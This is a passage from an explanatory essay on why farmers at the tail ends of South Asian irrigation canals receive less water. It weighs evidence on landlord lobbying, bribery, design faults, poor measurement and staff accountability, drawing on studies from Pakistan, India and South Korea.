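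The simplest version of their index of lobbying power is the average family landholding at one end of the channel. Another uses the holding of a family with more land than 98 per cent of the others. They also tried giving extra weight to landowners who had held influential positions, by raising their acreage to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, for example, an office-holding family with 100 acres counts as 1,000, while one with four acres counts as eight. Holding office therefore increases a large landowner's weight far more than a small one's.

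The department's gauges recorded how much of the authorised flow reached each end of a channel in the summer seasons of 2011 to 2014. Jacoby and Mansuri compared the two ends of the same channel, which removes the effect of conditions they share, such as poor soil in the district or a low river. They asked whether the gap was wider where the head had more influence than the tail. The table converts their main estimates from logarithms into percentages. A difference of one standard deviation between channels is fairly ordinary.

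| Balance of influence | Head's advantage in water, relative to entitlement | Head's advantage in land value per acre |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation towards the tail | 17 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Average channel | 31 per cent | 12 per cent |
| One standard deviation towards the head | 48 per cent | 22 per cent |

These effects are large. Half of the channels are no more than about nine kilometres long, and land at the head is worth clearly more than land at the tail unless the tail has the more influential landowners. But the water figures overstate the typical shortage, because channels with almost dry tails greatly raise an average of proportional gaps. By a simple average, the shortfall is only about 7 per cent of what the tail receives.

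The data also could not reject the prediction that influence at the head and influence at the tail have equal and opposite effects. In most versions of the water estimates, influence at the tail had a larger effect than influence at the head, and in one version almost twice as large, but the margins of error were too wide to tell whether the difference was real.

Influential positions had no detectable effect on water. They did appear to affect land values, but fewer than 1 per cent of families had held such a position, and the record-keepers who reported the positions also supplied the land values. The record-keepers may have valued land more highly along stretches of canal that they thought of as belonging to important people. The result for water is more reliable because it comes from gauges.

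Landowners at the head were not generally richer than those at the tail. The average family owned 8.4 acres at the head and 8.9 at the tail, and on the average channel the two ends had nearly equal influence. Lobbying had almost no effect on the overall distribution of land wealth. A large landowner who gets his outlet widened brings more water to every farmer who shares it, including the poorest.

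### What the comparison cannot rule out

Jacoby and Mansuri considered several other explanations. Unequal communities may find it harder to cooperate, but allowing for land inequality along the channel hardly changed the results. Large landowners own more wells, which might explain why land is worth more where these landowners are concentrated, but the effect of influence remained after allowing for wells.

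Researchers found it harder to establish whether the large holdings or the good water came first. On the Tungabhadra canal, Mollinga saw some farmers who happened to have well-placed land grow rich and buy more, and others who were already rich buy land in the best places. Jacoby and Mansuri point out that only 1.4 per cent of Punjab's farmland was sold over ten years, so holdings change slowly. But the British built most of these canals between 1880 and 1930, and small changes can add up over a century.

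A bigger problem is that the researchers observed neither lobbying nor bribes. They show that the allocation favours the end of the canal with the larger landowners, and infer that these landowners get the water by lobbying. An official who sold water to the highest bidder would also favour that end, because larger landowners could pay more, so the pattern fits Wade's account just as well. In *Enforcement for sale*, the journal version of the study, Jacoby and Mansuri (2020) ask how far the enforcement of official water shares is for sale, a question that covers both possibilities.

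### Landlords and their outlets in Chishtian

*Encroached Entitlements* (Azam and Rinaudo, 2004), an earlier study that looked directly at the outlets, describes the Chishtian area of southern Punjab, where canals supply about 23,000 farms. Nine landlord families, each with hundreds or thousands of hectares, dominate its politics. Together they own land on 38 per cent of the outlets, and all have members active in politics, some in the national or provincial parliament. Many farmers at the tails of the canals are refugees who came from India after the partition of 1947, or their descendants.

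In Azam and Rinaudo's model, a rich farmer upstream and a poor farmer downstream are entitled to the same amount of water. Each represents all the farmers on one outlet. First, the poor farmer lobbies politicians for an inspection of the canal, and the rich farmer lobbies against it. The rich farmer and the local official then secretly agree on how much extra water the farmer will take and how large a bribe he will pay. If an inspector comes, only the official faces punishment. They choose the amount of theft at which the value of a little more water equals the extra punishment the official can expect. The bribe compensates the official for his risk and gives him a share of the gain. His share is smaller if the rich farmer has more bargaining power.

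The poor farmer could in principle pay the rich farmer to leave the outlet alone, but the rich farmer could take the money, widen the outlet anyway and blame the river. The poor farmer cannot see an outlet that is underwater and several kilometres away, and when his supply falls he cannot tell whether the cause is theft or a low river. Gauges along the canal would make this cheating harder, but Azam and Rinaudo noticed that officials had let them decay.

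In the model, the poor farmer has to lobby at least twice as hard as the rich one. In Chishtian, the poor lobbied mainly by marching and demonstrating in the town, while the rich used quieter methods. If politicians become more responsive to lobbying, both sides spend more on it, but the amount of stolen water does not change. Azam and Rinaudo therefore regard the lobbying as pure waste and would like to insulate inspections from politics, though they doubt this is feasible in Pakistan.

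Jacoby and Mansuri's results suggest caution about shutting politicians out. On the channels they studied, the tail lost less water when its landowners had more influence. If the government excluded politicians but still rarely inspected the canals, tail-end farmers would lose one of their few ways of getting an inspector to come.

Azam and Rinaudo tested their model with measurements from January 1996, when the canals were dry and researchers could reach the outlets. They counted an outlet as deliberately enlarged if any dimension exceeded the official one by more than two centimetres, and 95 of the 423 outlets they analysed met this test. Rinaudo's 2002 study used the same Chishtian outlets, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

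Landlord families owned land on 68 per cent of the enlarged outlets and 47 per cent of the others. About 30 per cent of the outlets serving landlord families were enlarged, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. The difference remained after allowing for distance from the head of the canal, entitlement to water and several other factors. Enlargement was also more common where all the farmers came from long-established local families, whom people in the area considered the most willing to pay bribes.

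Even so, landlords explain only part of the tampering, since almost a third of the enlarged outlets served none of the nine families. The statistical model correctly classified 78.5 per cent of the outlets, but guessing that every outlet was unaltered would have been right for about 77.5 per cent. The model identifies groups that are more likely to tamper, but it is not much use for predicting which outlets have been tampered with.

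Azam and Rinaudo also found that outlets serving a member of parliament or a top civil servant were no more likely to be oversized than others. They take this as support for their model, in which the lobbying cancels out, although they concede that they may have measured influence badly. The support is weaker than it first appears, because a member of parliament with land on one outlet strengthens the farmers on that outlet and does nothing for their opponents. If political connections gave upstream farmers an advantage, it should have shown up here. Both Pakistani studies link extra water to large landowners, and neither finds that holding office brings more of it.

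### How farmers negotiate unequal shares on the Tungabhadra canal

Clearer rights for tail-end farmers might not make influence matter less. Their rights are already very clear on the Tungabhadra canal, where the Karnataka Irrigation Act of 1965 made it an offence to depart from the published crop zoning. But Mollinga found that farmers and officials share the water by quite different rules, which they have worked out among themselves over many seasons.

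Much of this bargaining is over the distributaries. The farmers on an outlet collect money, often according to how much land each has, to pay for guards and lobbying. They choose a capable farmer with a large holding to represent them. He argues with other outlets' representatives and visits officials and politicians at their offices and homes. When water is scarce, these leading farmers negotiate a timetable with the department's engineers. The timetable may divide the distributary into sections and give each one priority on certain days of the week. The department often announces it formally and prints it in pamphlets.

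The timetable is a compromise between getting water as far down the canal as possible and satisfying the most powerful villages. It leaves farmers at the tail with less than their legal share, but makes the supply somewhat more predictable than it would be if farmers at each outlet fought for water every day. Even disadvantaged farmers therefore have some reason to follow it, although many consider it unjust and contest it every season.

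If an engineer will not cooperate, the leading farmers go to the local legislator, who needs the votes they can deliver and has influence over the engineer's next posting. They can deliver the votes because poorer farmers depend on them for work and loans, and because they share some of the extra water with those farmers. Engineers still have some discretion because leading farmers on different stretches of the canal compete with one another.

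Unequal power affects small farmers even below the outlet, where each farmer's turn is proportional to his land. A small farmer expects to lose any dispute with a large farmer when demand peaks, so he plants a crop that needs less water and earns less money. A researcher who checked only whether each farmer received the water his crop needed might find nothing wrong, because the small farmer had given up the more valuable crop before the season began.

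Tail-end farmers tried to enforce their entitlements in court. Mollinga found that in the 1970s and 1980s they filed hundreds, perhaps thousands, of petitions at the High Court of Karnataka because they had not received the water due to them under the crop zoning. By the late 1980s they had lost confidence in going to court. Mollinga therefore doubts economists' proposals to improve canals by turning entitlements into private property rights. The farmers already had clear rights on paper, but could not get anyone to enforce them against people politicians depended on.

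His account describes how influence works in more detail than either Pakistani study, but it does not measure how much water irrigators gain through influence. A large landowner near the head of the canal has both a good location and good connections, and a description of one canal cannot easily separate their effects.

### A court order for the tail in Sindh

In July 2010, the Sindh High Court in Pakistan ruled on a petition from growers at the tail end of canals in Tando Allahyar. As the growers quoted the order to the newspaper Dawn four years later, upstream users were to get no water until the tail had received its supply, even if their outlets were officially sanctioned. The court also allowed the growers to report tampering with outlets.

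They said they had reported it and nothing had happened. Dodo Khan Baloch, one of the petitioners, claimed that 50 watercourses upstream were drawing enough water for 200, which would be four times their share, but he also said they were taking five times their sanctioned amount, so his figures are rough. Another farmer said influential landowners were cultivating all their land in an area where the rules allowed about a third. Meanwhile, farmers at the tail were growing cotton with well water, which was worse than canal water.

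The department's chief engineer for the area admitted that there had been mismanagement and tampering. He blamed the shortage entirely on the Loond community and said he had told his engineers to make sure water was available. Baloch chaired a vigilance committee that the department's field office had set up. The tail-end growers had a court order, an official committee and an admission from a senior engineer, but they still depended on the department's staff to reduce the flow upstream.

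The order gave them a stronger legal claim without changing who controlled the outlets or what those people stood to gain. But we cannot tell from the growers' complaint who was in charge. They accused officials of taking huge bribes from influential landlords, a description both Wade and his critics could accept.

### Extortion or pressure

The economist Barbara Harriss-White objects more generally to theories that place officials at the centre of corruption. In *India Working* (2003), which draws on long fieldwork in a market town in Tamil Nadu, she describes local business owners who evade taxes and regulations and bend the local state to their interests. The bribes such people pay may be small compared with what they gain, so a researcher who looks only at the money officials receive can miss those who benefit most.

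Her objection applies well to Chishtian. Azam and Rinaudo summarise earlier fieldwork on one canal there, in which Rinaudo and two colleagues estimated that farmers on nine enlarged outlets gained water worth an average of 55 dollars per hectare a year. Farmers on 40 outlets downstream lost an average of 7 dollars per hectare. The bribes came to only about 1.40 dollars per hectare, or 2.5 per cent of the gain.

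An engineer who could extort money would surely charge more than that. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the formal models. In Jacoby and Mansuri's model, the official always takes more than half of the gain from the extra water. In the version of Azam and Rinaudo's model that produces their main results, the bribe is at least half the value of the stolen water. Perhaps the officials accepted a small sum because they ran little risk of punishment, or because they feared a transfer more than they wanted the money. The estimate comes from informal interviews and the bribes varied widely, so it should not carry too much weight, but it suggests that the landowners had the upper hand.

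*Decentralizing corruption* (Jacoby, Mansuri and Fatima, 2021) found that water theft increased on channels that farmer organisations took over from the irrigation department, which would be surprising if officials were the main cause of theft.

None of this refutes Wade, who worked on different canals in another country. He described officials threatening farmers near the head as well as at the tail, which is hard to explain if staff merely do what head-end farmers want. He also acknowledged that a bribe is often hard to tell from extortion. In both cases money passes from a farmer to an official and water follows. Wade and his critics disagree about what would happen if the farmer refused to pay. On Wade's account the official would cut the farmer's supply below his entitlement, whereas on his critics' account an influential farmer could pressure the official into giving him the extra water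 anyway.

Comparing what farmers pay for the same extra water could show whether officials are extorting money or giving in to pressure. Influential farmers can afford to pay, so officials who extort should charge them at least as much as their neighbours. If officials are under pressure, influential farmers should pay less, or nothing.

An election would provide a better test. Suppose a landowner's ally loses his seat in the legislature while the engineer stays in his post. Researchers could measure the landowner's outlet, as they did in Chishtian, before and after the election, and ask what he paid each year. If he loses the extra water though he would still pay the old price, his political connection secured it. If he had been paying the going rate all along and nothing changes, the engineer was simply selling water. If he keeps the water but has to start paying for it, that would mean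 the department had been extorting money from everyone except those with the power to refuse. A change of engineer would be less informative because, on Wade's account, the new engineer would also have to pay for his post.

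## The view that design and poor measurement are to blame

Many large canals would leave the tail short even if nobody took a bribe or put pressure on an engineer. Planners promised water to more land than the canals could serve, much of the water leaks away before it arrives, and staff often cannot set a gate to give a steady flow. Some sceptics add that the shortage is poorly documented and doubt that the tail gets as little water as farmers there claim.

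Syed Hashim Ali was the top civil servant in Andhra Pradesh's ministry for command area development during the years of Wade's fieldwork. The ministry tried to get more land irrigated from finished canals. Ali described what he found in a paper issued with the Overseas Development Institute's *Irrigation Management Network Newsletter 7a* (1983).

### Water that never arrives

In the winter of 1978–79 officials chose twelve minors, the small channels that branch off a distributary, and planned to have the farmers below each outlet take water in turns. None of the twelve could deliver its planned flow at every outlet. After spending nearly 10,000 rupees on each minor, the officials discovered that the distributaries feeding them were short of water too. The designers had greatly underestimated losses in the main canal. They had also allowed every distributary the same amount of water per acre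 whatever its length, although longer channels leak more.

Planners intended the Nagarjunasagar Left Canal to irrigate 918,000 acres, but in 1979–80 farmers irrigated 401,000. A study had warned two years earlier that the last 70 miles of the main canal might get very little water.

Engineers could sometimes recover much of the lost water by running the canal differently. On an unfinished distributary of the Sri Ramasagar project, they calculated that 27,606 acres needed about 83 cusecs (cubic feet per second) at the outlets, added 60 per cent for seepage, and allowed 140 cusecs at the head. From the actual flows, they then realised that the last stretch needed 33 cusecs and would get about 5. They switched from running the whole distributary all week to supplying the upper part for three days and the lower part for four, at higher flows, because a wide channel with little water in it loses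 a large share through its bed. In tests on three minors, the fuller flow cut seepage from 60 to about 25 per cent. The calculated shortage in the lower part fell to less than 4 cusecs, without any head-end farmer having to give up water he was entitled to.

The Dutch irrigation engineer Lucas Horst explained in another paper in the same series that the structures in a canal also affect who bears a shortage. Water often enters an outlet through a submerged hole, while the rest continues down the canal over a weir, a low wall across the channel. When the water level drops, the flow over a weir falls much faster than the flow through a hole, so the outlet keeps most of its supply and the canal below it takes most of the loss.

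The earlier example of ten outlets, each entitled to 10 units, shows how this effect accumulates along the canal. Suppose the canal carries only 90 units and crosses a weir after every outlet but the last. If the depth above each outlet hole and each weir falls in the same proportion, the standard hydraulic formulas give the first outlet 9.6 units and the last only 6.1. The last outlet loses nearly 40 per cent of its water and the first loses 4 per cent, although nobody has touched a gate. If the outlets were weirs and the canal flowed through holes instead, most of the loss would fall on the outlets near the head.

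These problems have persisted since the 1980s. *Managing irrigation systems* (2026) attributes uneven water distribution on large schemes around the world, including Gezira in Sudan, to ageing infrastructure, weak maintenance and allocation rules drawn up for past crops and climates.

### The neglected main canal

Governments spent years trying to fix the wrong part of canal systems. According to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), programmes in the 1970s concentrated on levelling fields and improving how farmers applied water, because the waste people noticed most was below the farm outlets. In *Managing the main system*, Chambers and Wade (1980) called the running of the main canal "canal irrigation's blind spot". *Canal irrigation at night*, a later article by Chambers, lists related biases, such as paying more attention to construction than to maintenance, and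 to the head of the canal than to its tail.

In *Canal Irrigation Management in India*, Robert Chambers, then working for the Ford Foundation in New Delhi, attributed the neglect partly to professional training. Engineers learned more about building canals than operating them, while sociologists studied villages and economists studied costs and prices. Nobody's training centred on how water gets from the dam to the crop. Water is also very hard to measure, because it seeps, evaporates and flows through the night. The new command area authorities also had bureaucratic reasons to work below the outlet, since no other department had claimed that area.

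Work below the outlet achieves little if the flow through it is unsteady. Chambers cites an outlet in Gujarat, in western India, where farmers were supposed to share water by taking timed turns. The flow ranged from under half a cusec to two cusecs in a single day. A farmer whose turn came when the flow was low could get a quarter of the water his neighbour got in the same time.

More recent appraisals found the same fault in much of Asia. Thierry Facon of the FAO reports on a programme, begun in 2000, in which engineers from national irrigation agencies assessed their own large rice canals. In almost every country, the main canals supplied the branches unreliably and unfairly. None of the systems had storage along the way to absorb fluctuations. When water ran short, the upstream branches took their full allocation and left little for the rest.

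Some operating practices made matters worse. In Nepal's Sunsari Morang system, operators who wanted to adjust the flow into one branch raised or lowered the water level in the whole main canal. If they raised it too far, they opened a safety gate and released the excess into a drain. In Thailand, offices fought over how much water crossed the boundaries of their stretches of canal, and neglected the flow into the branches. These practices wasted water or sent it to the wrong place, but Facon does not suggest that the operators made money from them.

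### Horst's case for simpler structures

Horst thought engineers were partly to blame for building canals that only a skilled and honest staff could run. A conventional gate opens to any height so each branch can get exactly what its crops need that week, but someone has to keep resetting it. Farmers cannot tell what the right setting is, so an operator can sell a small adjustment with little risk of discovery. Horst claimed that the amount of corruption depends directly on the type of structure. He expected more training and measuring devices to do little good, because they would give an overstretched staff more to get wrong.

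One of his alternatives was the proportional divider, a fixed structure that splits the flow according to how much land lies below each opening. It has no gates to adjust, and it spreads any shortage evenly. Farmers could see for themselves that the division was fair, and the department would need fewer field staff. But the divider cannot give extra water to land where the crop needs more.

Horst's favourite design added a small reservoir for each group of farmers, much like Wade's proposal for reservoirs along the canal. In his example, 30 hectares of crops use 8 millimetres of water a day. A one-hectare pond with 1.2 metres of usable depth holds 12,000 cubic metres, enough for five days. If the canal water came late, the farmers could irrigate from the pond and decide among themselves how to share it. They could also keep fish in it, which might pay for much of the digging.

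Horst acknowledged that the ponds would take up 2 to 4 per cent of the land and would not suit very steep, very flat or porous ground. He also noted that the tail would still run short if the canal filled the upstream ponds first, and he admitted that some of his assumptions lacked hard evidence so far. C. H. Swan, an engineer who commented on the paper, warned that the ponds might spread malaria and schistosomiasis, a disease carried by water snails.

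Later experience supports only part of Horst's argument. According to Facon, farmers in Sunsari Morang immediately subverted a system of proportional division. In the Philippines, most of the fixed weirs that agencies installed to steady the water level were vandalised. The outlets in Chishtian also count against Horst's claim, since they have no gates and farmers still bribed officials.

Fixed structures do make cheating easier to prove. A patroller can raise a gate at night and lower it before the engineer arrives, but an enlarged outlet stays enlarged until somebody repairs it. Azam and Rinaudo could count the altered outlets only because they could compare each one with its official dimensions. But most systems still have adjustable gates. *Simpler designs for irrigation distribution systems*, a review of Horst's later book *The Dilemmas of Water Division*, reports his conclusion that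 design criteria have hardly changed since colonial times.

### Who counts the irrigated land

India's official figures for irrigated land give little information about how much water the tail receives. In most states, the figures come from the *girdawari*, a village-by-village record of crops, according to an official review from around 2000 published by the statistics ministry, MoSPI. The agriculture ministry publishes the totals three to four years later. The water ministry has a separate series on how much of the canals' irrigation capacity farmers are using. The two series differ widely, partly because the ministries use different definitions.

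Counting irrigated acres also hides differences in how well each acre is irrigated. Chambers quotes a 1981 estimate that only about half the area officially irrigated by canals in India was effectively irrigated, while the rest got erratic and partial supplies. He was not sure the figure was accurate.

Officials also have reasons to misreport the figures. The government can charge for a field recorded as irrigated, so a farmer may prefer the village record-keeper to leave it out. An engineer has the opposite interest, because a large irrigated area makes his canal look successful. The chief engineer of the Nagarjunasagar Left Canal reported in 1978–79 that farmers were using 90 per cent of its capacity. The following year, the irrigated area was 44 per cent of the planned total. He may have been counting only the part of the canal that was ready, but readers could not have told from his report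 how much land was dry. When Hashim Ali's programme later brought water to new land there, the irrigation, agriculture and revenue departments gave very different figures for the area added.

In *On the sociology of irrigation* (1985), Wade argued that errors in India's irrigation statistics were large enough to cast doubt on careful economic studies of canal projects. He was more concerned about what the errors meant for running the canals. Without reliable information about results, he wrote, officials on large schemes cannot manage a canal and can only administer its inputs. A superintending engineer can check that his staff have spent the maintenance grant, filled the patrollers' posts and released the scheduled volume from the dam. But if he cannot tell whether the tail-end crop got its water, he cannot know whether any of this worked. He also cannot distinguish an honest subordinate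 who runs a difficult canal from a corrupt one who runs an easy canal badly.

Even the amount of water entering each branch is often a guess. Facon reports that staff rarely calibrate their gates by checking how much water passes at each setting. In the Krishna delta in Andhra Pradesh, they used a formula for water flowing beneath a partly closed gate even when the gate was fully open. Many field operators across Asia ignored the flow targets and kept the water at whatever level stopped farmers from complaining. This works badly for farmers at the tail, who are furthest from the operator and may have given up on the canal years ago.

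### Greener fields at the head

Farmers' complaints are also hard to check if officials cannot measure how much water reaches the tail. Arif Anwar, who headed the Pakistan office of the International Water Management Institute, a research organisation, told Dialogue Earth's *Irrigation in Pakistan* that he had found little factual evidence for tail-end farmers' claims. He accepted that fields near the head usually look greener. But canals leak, and the water that seeps into the ground near the head is usually better than the groundwater further away. The greener fields may therefore be due to better well water rather than an unfair share of canal water.

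His point weakens any argument based on how the crops look. Satellite images have the same limitation. Analysts can use them to estimate how green each field's crop is and how much water it gives off, but cannot tell whether the water came from a canal or a well. To find out what the canal delivered, they would also need flow readings at both ends over a whole season. Facon found that tail-end farmers with cheap pumps often grow more crops than their neighbours upstream, so a green tail does not prove that the canal reached it either.

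However, Anwar's objection goes too far as a general doubt about tail-end shortage in Pakistan. The gauge readings that Jacoby and Mansuri analysed measured flow in the canal itself, so good wells at the head cannot explain the gap they found. Irrigation staff would have had little reason to exaggerate a shortage that reflected badly on them. But the simple average gap was modest, which gives Anwar some support against the more dramatic claims.

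Khalid Mohtadullah, another Pakistani water specialist, disagreed with him and told Dialogue Earth that he had seen serious inequity along the canals. One tail-end landowner, Bilal Israel Khan, sent the reporter pictures of an outlet more than 18 inches wide, when the usual maximum is six. The pictures are good evidence that somebody enlarged that outlet, but they don't show how much of the district's shortage was due to theft. Abdul Sattar, an irrigation official, said that the district needed 1,900 cusecs and was receiving 554, and that the rivers didn't have enough water for everyone.

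A fair share of canal water also matters more where the groundwater is poor. Khan said that the water under his land was too salty to use. If he got as much canal water as a farmer at the head, he would still have less to irrigate with, because that farmer could make up any shortfall from his well.

### A distributary running above capacity

Farmers and officials can disagree about a canal even when its flow has been measured, as they did in the Indian state of Punjab in June 2024. Watts, in *Tail-end farmers in south-western Punjab grapple with severe water shortage*, found the Panjawa minor dry, water tanks empty and orchards parched. The water department denied the report. According to Gill in the same newspaper, the department said the Panjawa distributary had run continuously since April at 110 to 114 per cent of capacity, apart from a scheduled closure from 22 to 28 June.

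The reporter's article is dated 28 June, so he probably visited during the closure, and both accounts could be accurate. If the canal had run at the stated rate since 1 April, its average flow up to the end of the closure would have been 101 to 105 per cent of capacity, even with a completely dry week. A farmer whose trees needed water that week would still have had none.

The department's figure also leaves out how much water the farmers needed. Capacity is the flow a channel is designed to carry, so a channel can run full without meeting demand. Sukhjit Singh, the engineer in charge of the area, in effect agreed with the farmers that there was a shortage. He said his division required 4,000 cusecs and was getting 3,400, so he was closing channels in turn.

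A single figure for a distributary also doesn't show who received the water. If staff measured the flow at the head, the tail could still have been dry, as in the ten-outlet example. The high water level might even have favoured the upper outlets.

Gill's own report, from another part of Punjab, shows that the presence of water at the tail can be misleading too. In the border village of Bhalo Patti, canal water had reached the tail for the first time in about fifteen years, but the level was too low for irrigation. A farm labourer said the water had come that far only because farmers upstream were using their wells instead. An official who recorded only that water had reached the tail would have been right, but would have missed that farmers could not irrigate with it.

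### Who gains from poor measurement

Engineers who blame design have to explain why the faults last so long. Few of the faults can have begun as a way of making money, since the planners who underestimated seepage would not be there to collect bribes decades later. But the people who run a canal now may prefer not to fix them. If nobody knows how much water should come through a gate, an official who lowers the gate and a head-end farmer who takes too much water can both blame the design.

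Hashim Ali met both kinds of evasion. When he asked staff on the Nagarjunasagar Left Canal what made it hard to operate, they said they had no special problems. He then took out eight photographs of major defects in one distributary. The chief engineer had agreed to a new system of sharing water, but soon wrote that it was unsuitable for red soils, then that it was unsuitable for rice, and then that it had failed. At the end of the season he reported a success. Elsewhere, a powerful farmer showed Hashim Ali a field under water to prove that it was too wet for the dry crops it was zoned for. The farmer had flooded it just before the visit, so it was not evidence that zoning ignores the soil, though that complaint is often fair, as Wade recognised.

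Those who collect information can have interests too. According to MoSPI's review, states were reluctant to hand over data because they were competing for water. In *Ignorance, Error and Myth in South Asian Irrigation* (2013), Chambers recalled that "dishonest research" and impractical policies had puzzled him in Delhi until he began to understand the interests involved, and he regretted not having spoken out.

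Still, ignorance and overwork, rather than corruption, explain some of this. One executive engineer on the Left Canal was responsible for 83 distributaries serving more than 230,000 acres. Engineers on the Sri Ramasagar project, who worked for the same department under the same state government, measured their losses and cooperated fully with Hashim Ali's staff. If engineers everywhere had wanted to hide how their canals ran, these engineers would have had as much reason to refuse, although their canal was newer and the World Bank was watching closely. Facon also found that engineers who had proposed little more than standard repairs before their training drew up quite different plans once they learned of better options, though writing such a plan in a workshop is easier than carrying it out.

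Events on a distributary of the old Kurnool-Cuddapah Canal suggest that poor design and local power can sustain each other. For more than twenty years, influential farmers near the head had grown rice illegally on 220 acres, and the tail-end village had gone short of water. The channel had 21 open cuts in its banks and no way to control the flow into its branches. In 1980 engineers closed the cuts, rebuilt the outlets and installed the first gauge at the head. They then shut the upstream village's outlets, and water reached the tail.

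The repairs alone were not enough. A leading farmer in a village along the way blocked a drain to grow rice, and others joined him in threatening to throw bombs at the assistant engineer. The police arrested the farmer twice. He and his allies appealed to the local legislator, but the tail-end villagers persuaded the legislator to stay out of it. By the end of the season, farmers in the lower part had irrigated 380 acres, compared with 140 the year before, although the average flow had dropped from 9 cusecs to 5.4. These results come from one distributary in one unusually dry season. Hashim Ali thought the irrigation department might need twice as many operating staff to do the same work on its own.

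## The view that canal staff must answer to irrigators

Hashim Ali suggested doubling the operating staff, but that would not change whom they had to please. Some researchers think the staff's lack of accountability to farmers is a bigger problem than understaffing. They think staff will work to get water to the last field only if their jobs or pay depend on the farmers who use it, and farmers will leave the gates alone only if they expect the staff to do that work.

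Wade made much of this case himself in his 1985 paper on trust. He noticed that canal managers who lost water to thieves usually asked for harsher penalties. He thought these would fail, because the law deters people effectively only when few of them are likely to break it. If most farmers along a canal would steal water given the chance, no department can afford enough guards to stop them, so the rules work only if most farmers obey willingly.

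### A farmer who would rather wait

Theorists often treat shared water as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the others do, so all cheat and all end up worse off. Wade (1986), in *The Management of Common Property Resources*, argued that this model rarely fits a village. It assumes the players choose only once, without knowing what the others have chosen. Farmers on the same channel irrigate season after season, and can often see whose field is wet. A farmer who takes water out of turn has to consider that his neighbours may notice and do the same, leaving less for him.

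Suppose a farmer makes 1,000 rupees from his crop if everyone waits and the water comes on time. If he takes water early and nobody copies him, he makes 1,200. If the others copy him, there is a scramble and he makes 400. If both outcomes are equally likely, taking water early earns him 800 rupees on average, so he would rather wait. The table also shows what he can expect if he waits and the water does not come.

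| | The others wait and the staff deliver on time | The others take water early, or the staff fail to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| He waits | 1,000 | 100 |
| He takes water early | 800 | 400 |

On these figures he should wait only if he is more than 60 per cent sure that his neighbours will wait and the staff will deliver. If he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that his neighbours will wait and an independent 70 per cent chance that the staff will deliver, the chance of both is 56 per cent. Waiting is then worth 604 rupees on average and taking water early is worth 624, so he opens the gate at night, although he would have preferred an orderly season. If his confidence in the staff rose to 80 per cent, the chance of both would be 64 per cent and he would wait.

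A canal official can therefore reduce theft without catching anyone, by delivering water when he said he would. Wade admitted that his argument was hypothetical. His best evidence came from experiments in which people's ideas of fairness affected whether they contributed to a common good, and he conceded that these were very different from irrigation.

The argument is weakest for the farmer at the first outlet, because he gains 1,200 rupees by taking water early no matter what the farmers below him do. He would need some other reason to care whether water reaches the tail.

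### Hart's "syndrome of anarchy"

In 1978 Henry Hart described a "syndrome of anarchy" on Indian canals. As Wade summarises it, farmers do not believe they will get water on time if they stop stealing it, and officials do not believe farmers will stop stealing if the water comes on time. Each side then acts as the other expects. An engineer sees little point in setting his gates carefully when he finds them out of position every morning, and a farmer whose turn comes late every week has little reason to leave them alone. The same thing can happen between villages even where farmers within each village share water peacefully.

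Wade thought the government had to go first, by showing over a long period that it could deliver the promised amounts of water if farmers did not interfere. In the example above, a farmer who goes first gets 100 rupees and changes nothing.

Indian departments were badly placed to win this trust. Wade argued that people accept an official's authority if they think he is competent and means well. The patrollers came from landless families and had little standing among farmers. Most engineers had spent their careers on construction. If a tenth of the posts involve running finished canals, an engineer can expect to spend about a tenth of his career doing it, and until the 1980s nobody trained him for it. Farmers rarely saw him, he might have paid for his post, and he usually left it within 15 to 20 months.

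Hart's explanation is more hopeful than Wade's account of engineers who sold water. If, as Hart suggests, farmers and engineers would both prefer an orderly canal but distrust each other, one honest and competent engineer could start to put things right. In Wade's account, engineers profit from farmers' fear of a shortage, so they have no reason to try. Wade accepted that both explanations could be true, so he looked for organisations that gave their staff a reason to be trustworthy.

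### Patrollers in Andhra Pradesh and South Korea

Wade found one in South Korea, where he did three months of fieldwork in 1979. A separate public body ran each canal system or watershed there. These bodies were called Farmland Improvement Associations, although farmers did not elect or control them. In his 1992 comparison, Wade showed that the Korean rules for patrollers were almost the reverse of those in Andhra Pradesh.

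| | Andhra Pradesh | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the patroller | The engineer in charge of the subdivision | The headmen of the villages he serves, subject to the association's approval |
| Whether he farms | No more than a marginal plot | He must farm land on his own stretch of canal |
| Where he comes from | Outside the area he serves | He must live in the area he serves |
| How long he stays | Permanent job, with a new post every six years | One year at a time, if the headmen renominate him |
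| Who supervises him | A foreman with five or six patrollers | An employee who supervises only him, alongside other duties |
| Who pays for operation | The state government | Mainly farmers, through water charges |
| How information travels | Up the hierarchy, rank by rank | Directly from the canal to staff of every rank |
| Who checks from outside | Auditors, who examine the accounts | Ministry inspectors, who examine the accounts and the canals |

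The rules in Andhra Pradesh kept a patroller away from relatives and neighbours he might favour. They were also meant to make him loyal to the department, but Wade found that patrollers identified much more closely with local people than with the engineers, who belonged to a different social class. The department had given up the advantages of local staff without gaining the patrollers' loyalty.

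A Korean patroller cycled through 100 to 150 hectares twice a day, opening and shutting gates. If the channel ran dry, his own rice suffered too. He could still have watered his own field first, or his cousin's, but he needed the headmen of several villages to renominate him the next year. He therefore could not safely favor one village at the expense of the rest. He might have got away with neglecting a single village if the other headmen were satisfied, so the renomination rule probably protected a small village at the tail less well than it protected farmers in general.

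### A clerk on a motorcycle

The Korean method of supervision was expensive. Every employee other than the patrollers, including the male clerks, had to check on one patroller once or twice a week without warning, and the association provided light motorcycles for these visits. An association with 30 patrollers would have needed 30 other employees to make a total of 30 to 60 trips a week. In Andhra Pradesh, five or six foremen would have supervised that many patrollers.

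However, the employees stopped to talk to farmers, including those on other patrollers' stretches. A farmer with a dry field could complain to a passing clerk or engineer, whereas in Andhra Pradesh he would normally have complained first to the patroller. A Korean patroller who took money to leave a gate open had to hide it from many more people. These conversations partly made up for the lack of any formal way for farmers to consult the staff. Korean farmers had no more official say in running the organisation than Indian farmers did.

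### Who paid the staff

The associations charged farmers a fee for each irrigated hectare and used the money to pay salaries and maintain the canals. The association that Wade studied in detail covered about 80 per cent of its running costs this way. In most Indian states a separate department collected the water charges, and even where the irrigation department collected them, its budget did not depend on how much it collected.

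In the earlier example of a canal with ten outlets, the last two outlets got no water. If each outlet serves the same area and farmers pay only for land that gets water, an association running that canal would lose a fifth of its fees, while an Indian department would get the same grant. But the association has this incentive only if farmers can withhold payment. If it could collect the full charge for a dry field, it would have little financial reason to send water there.

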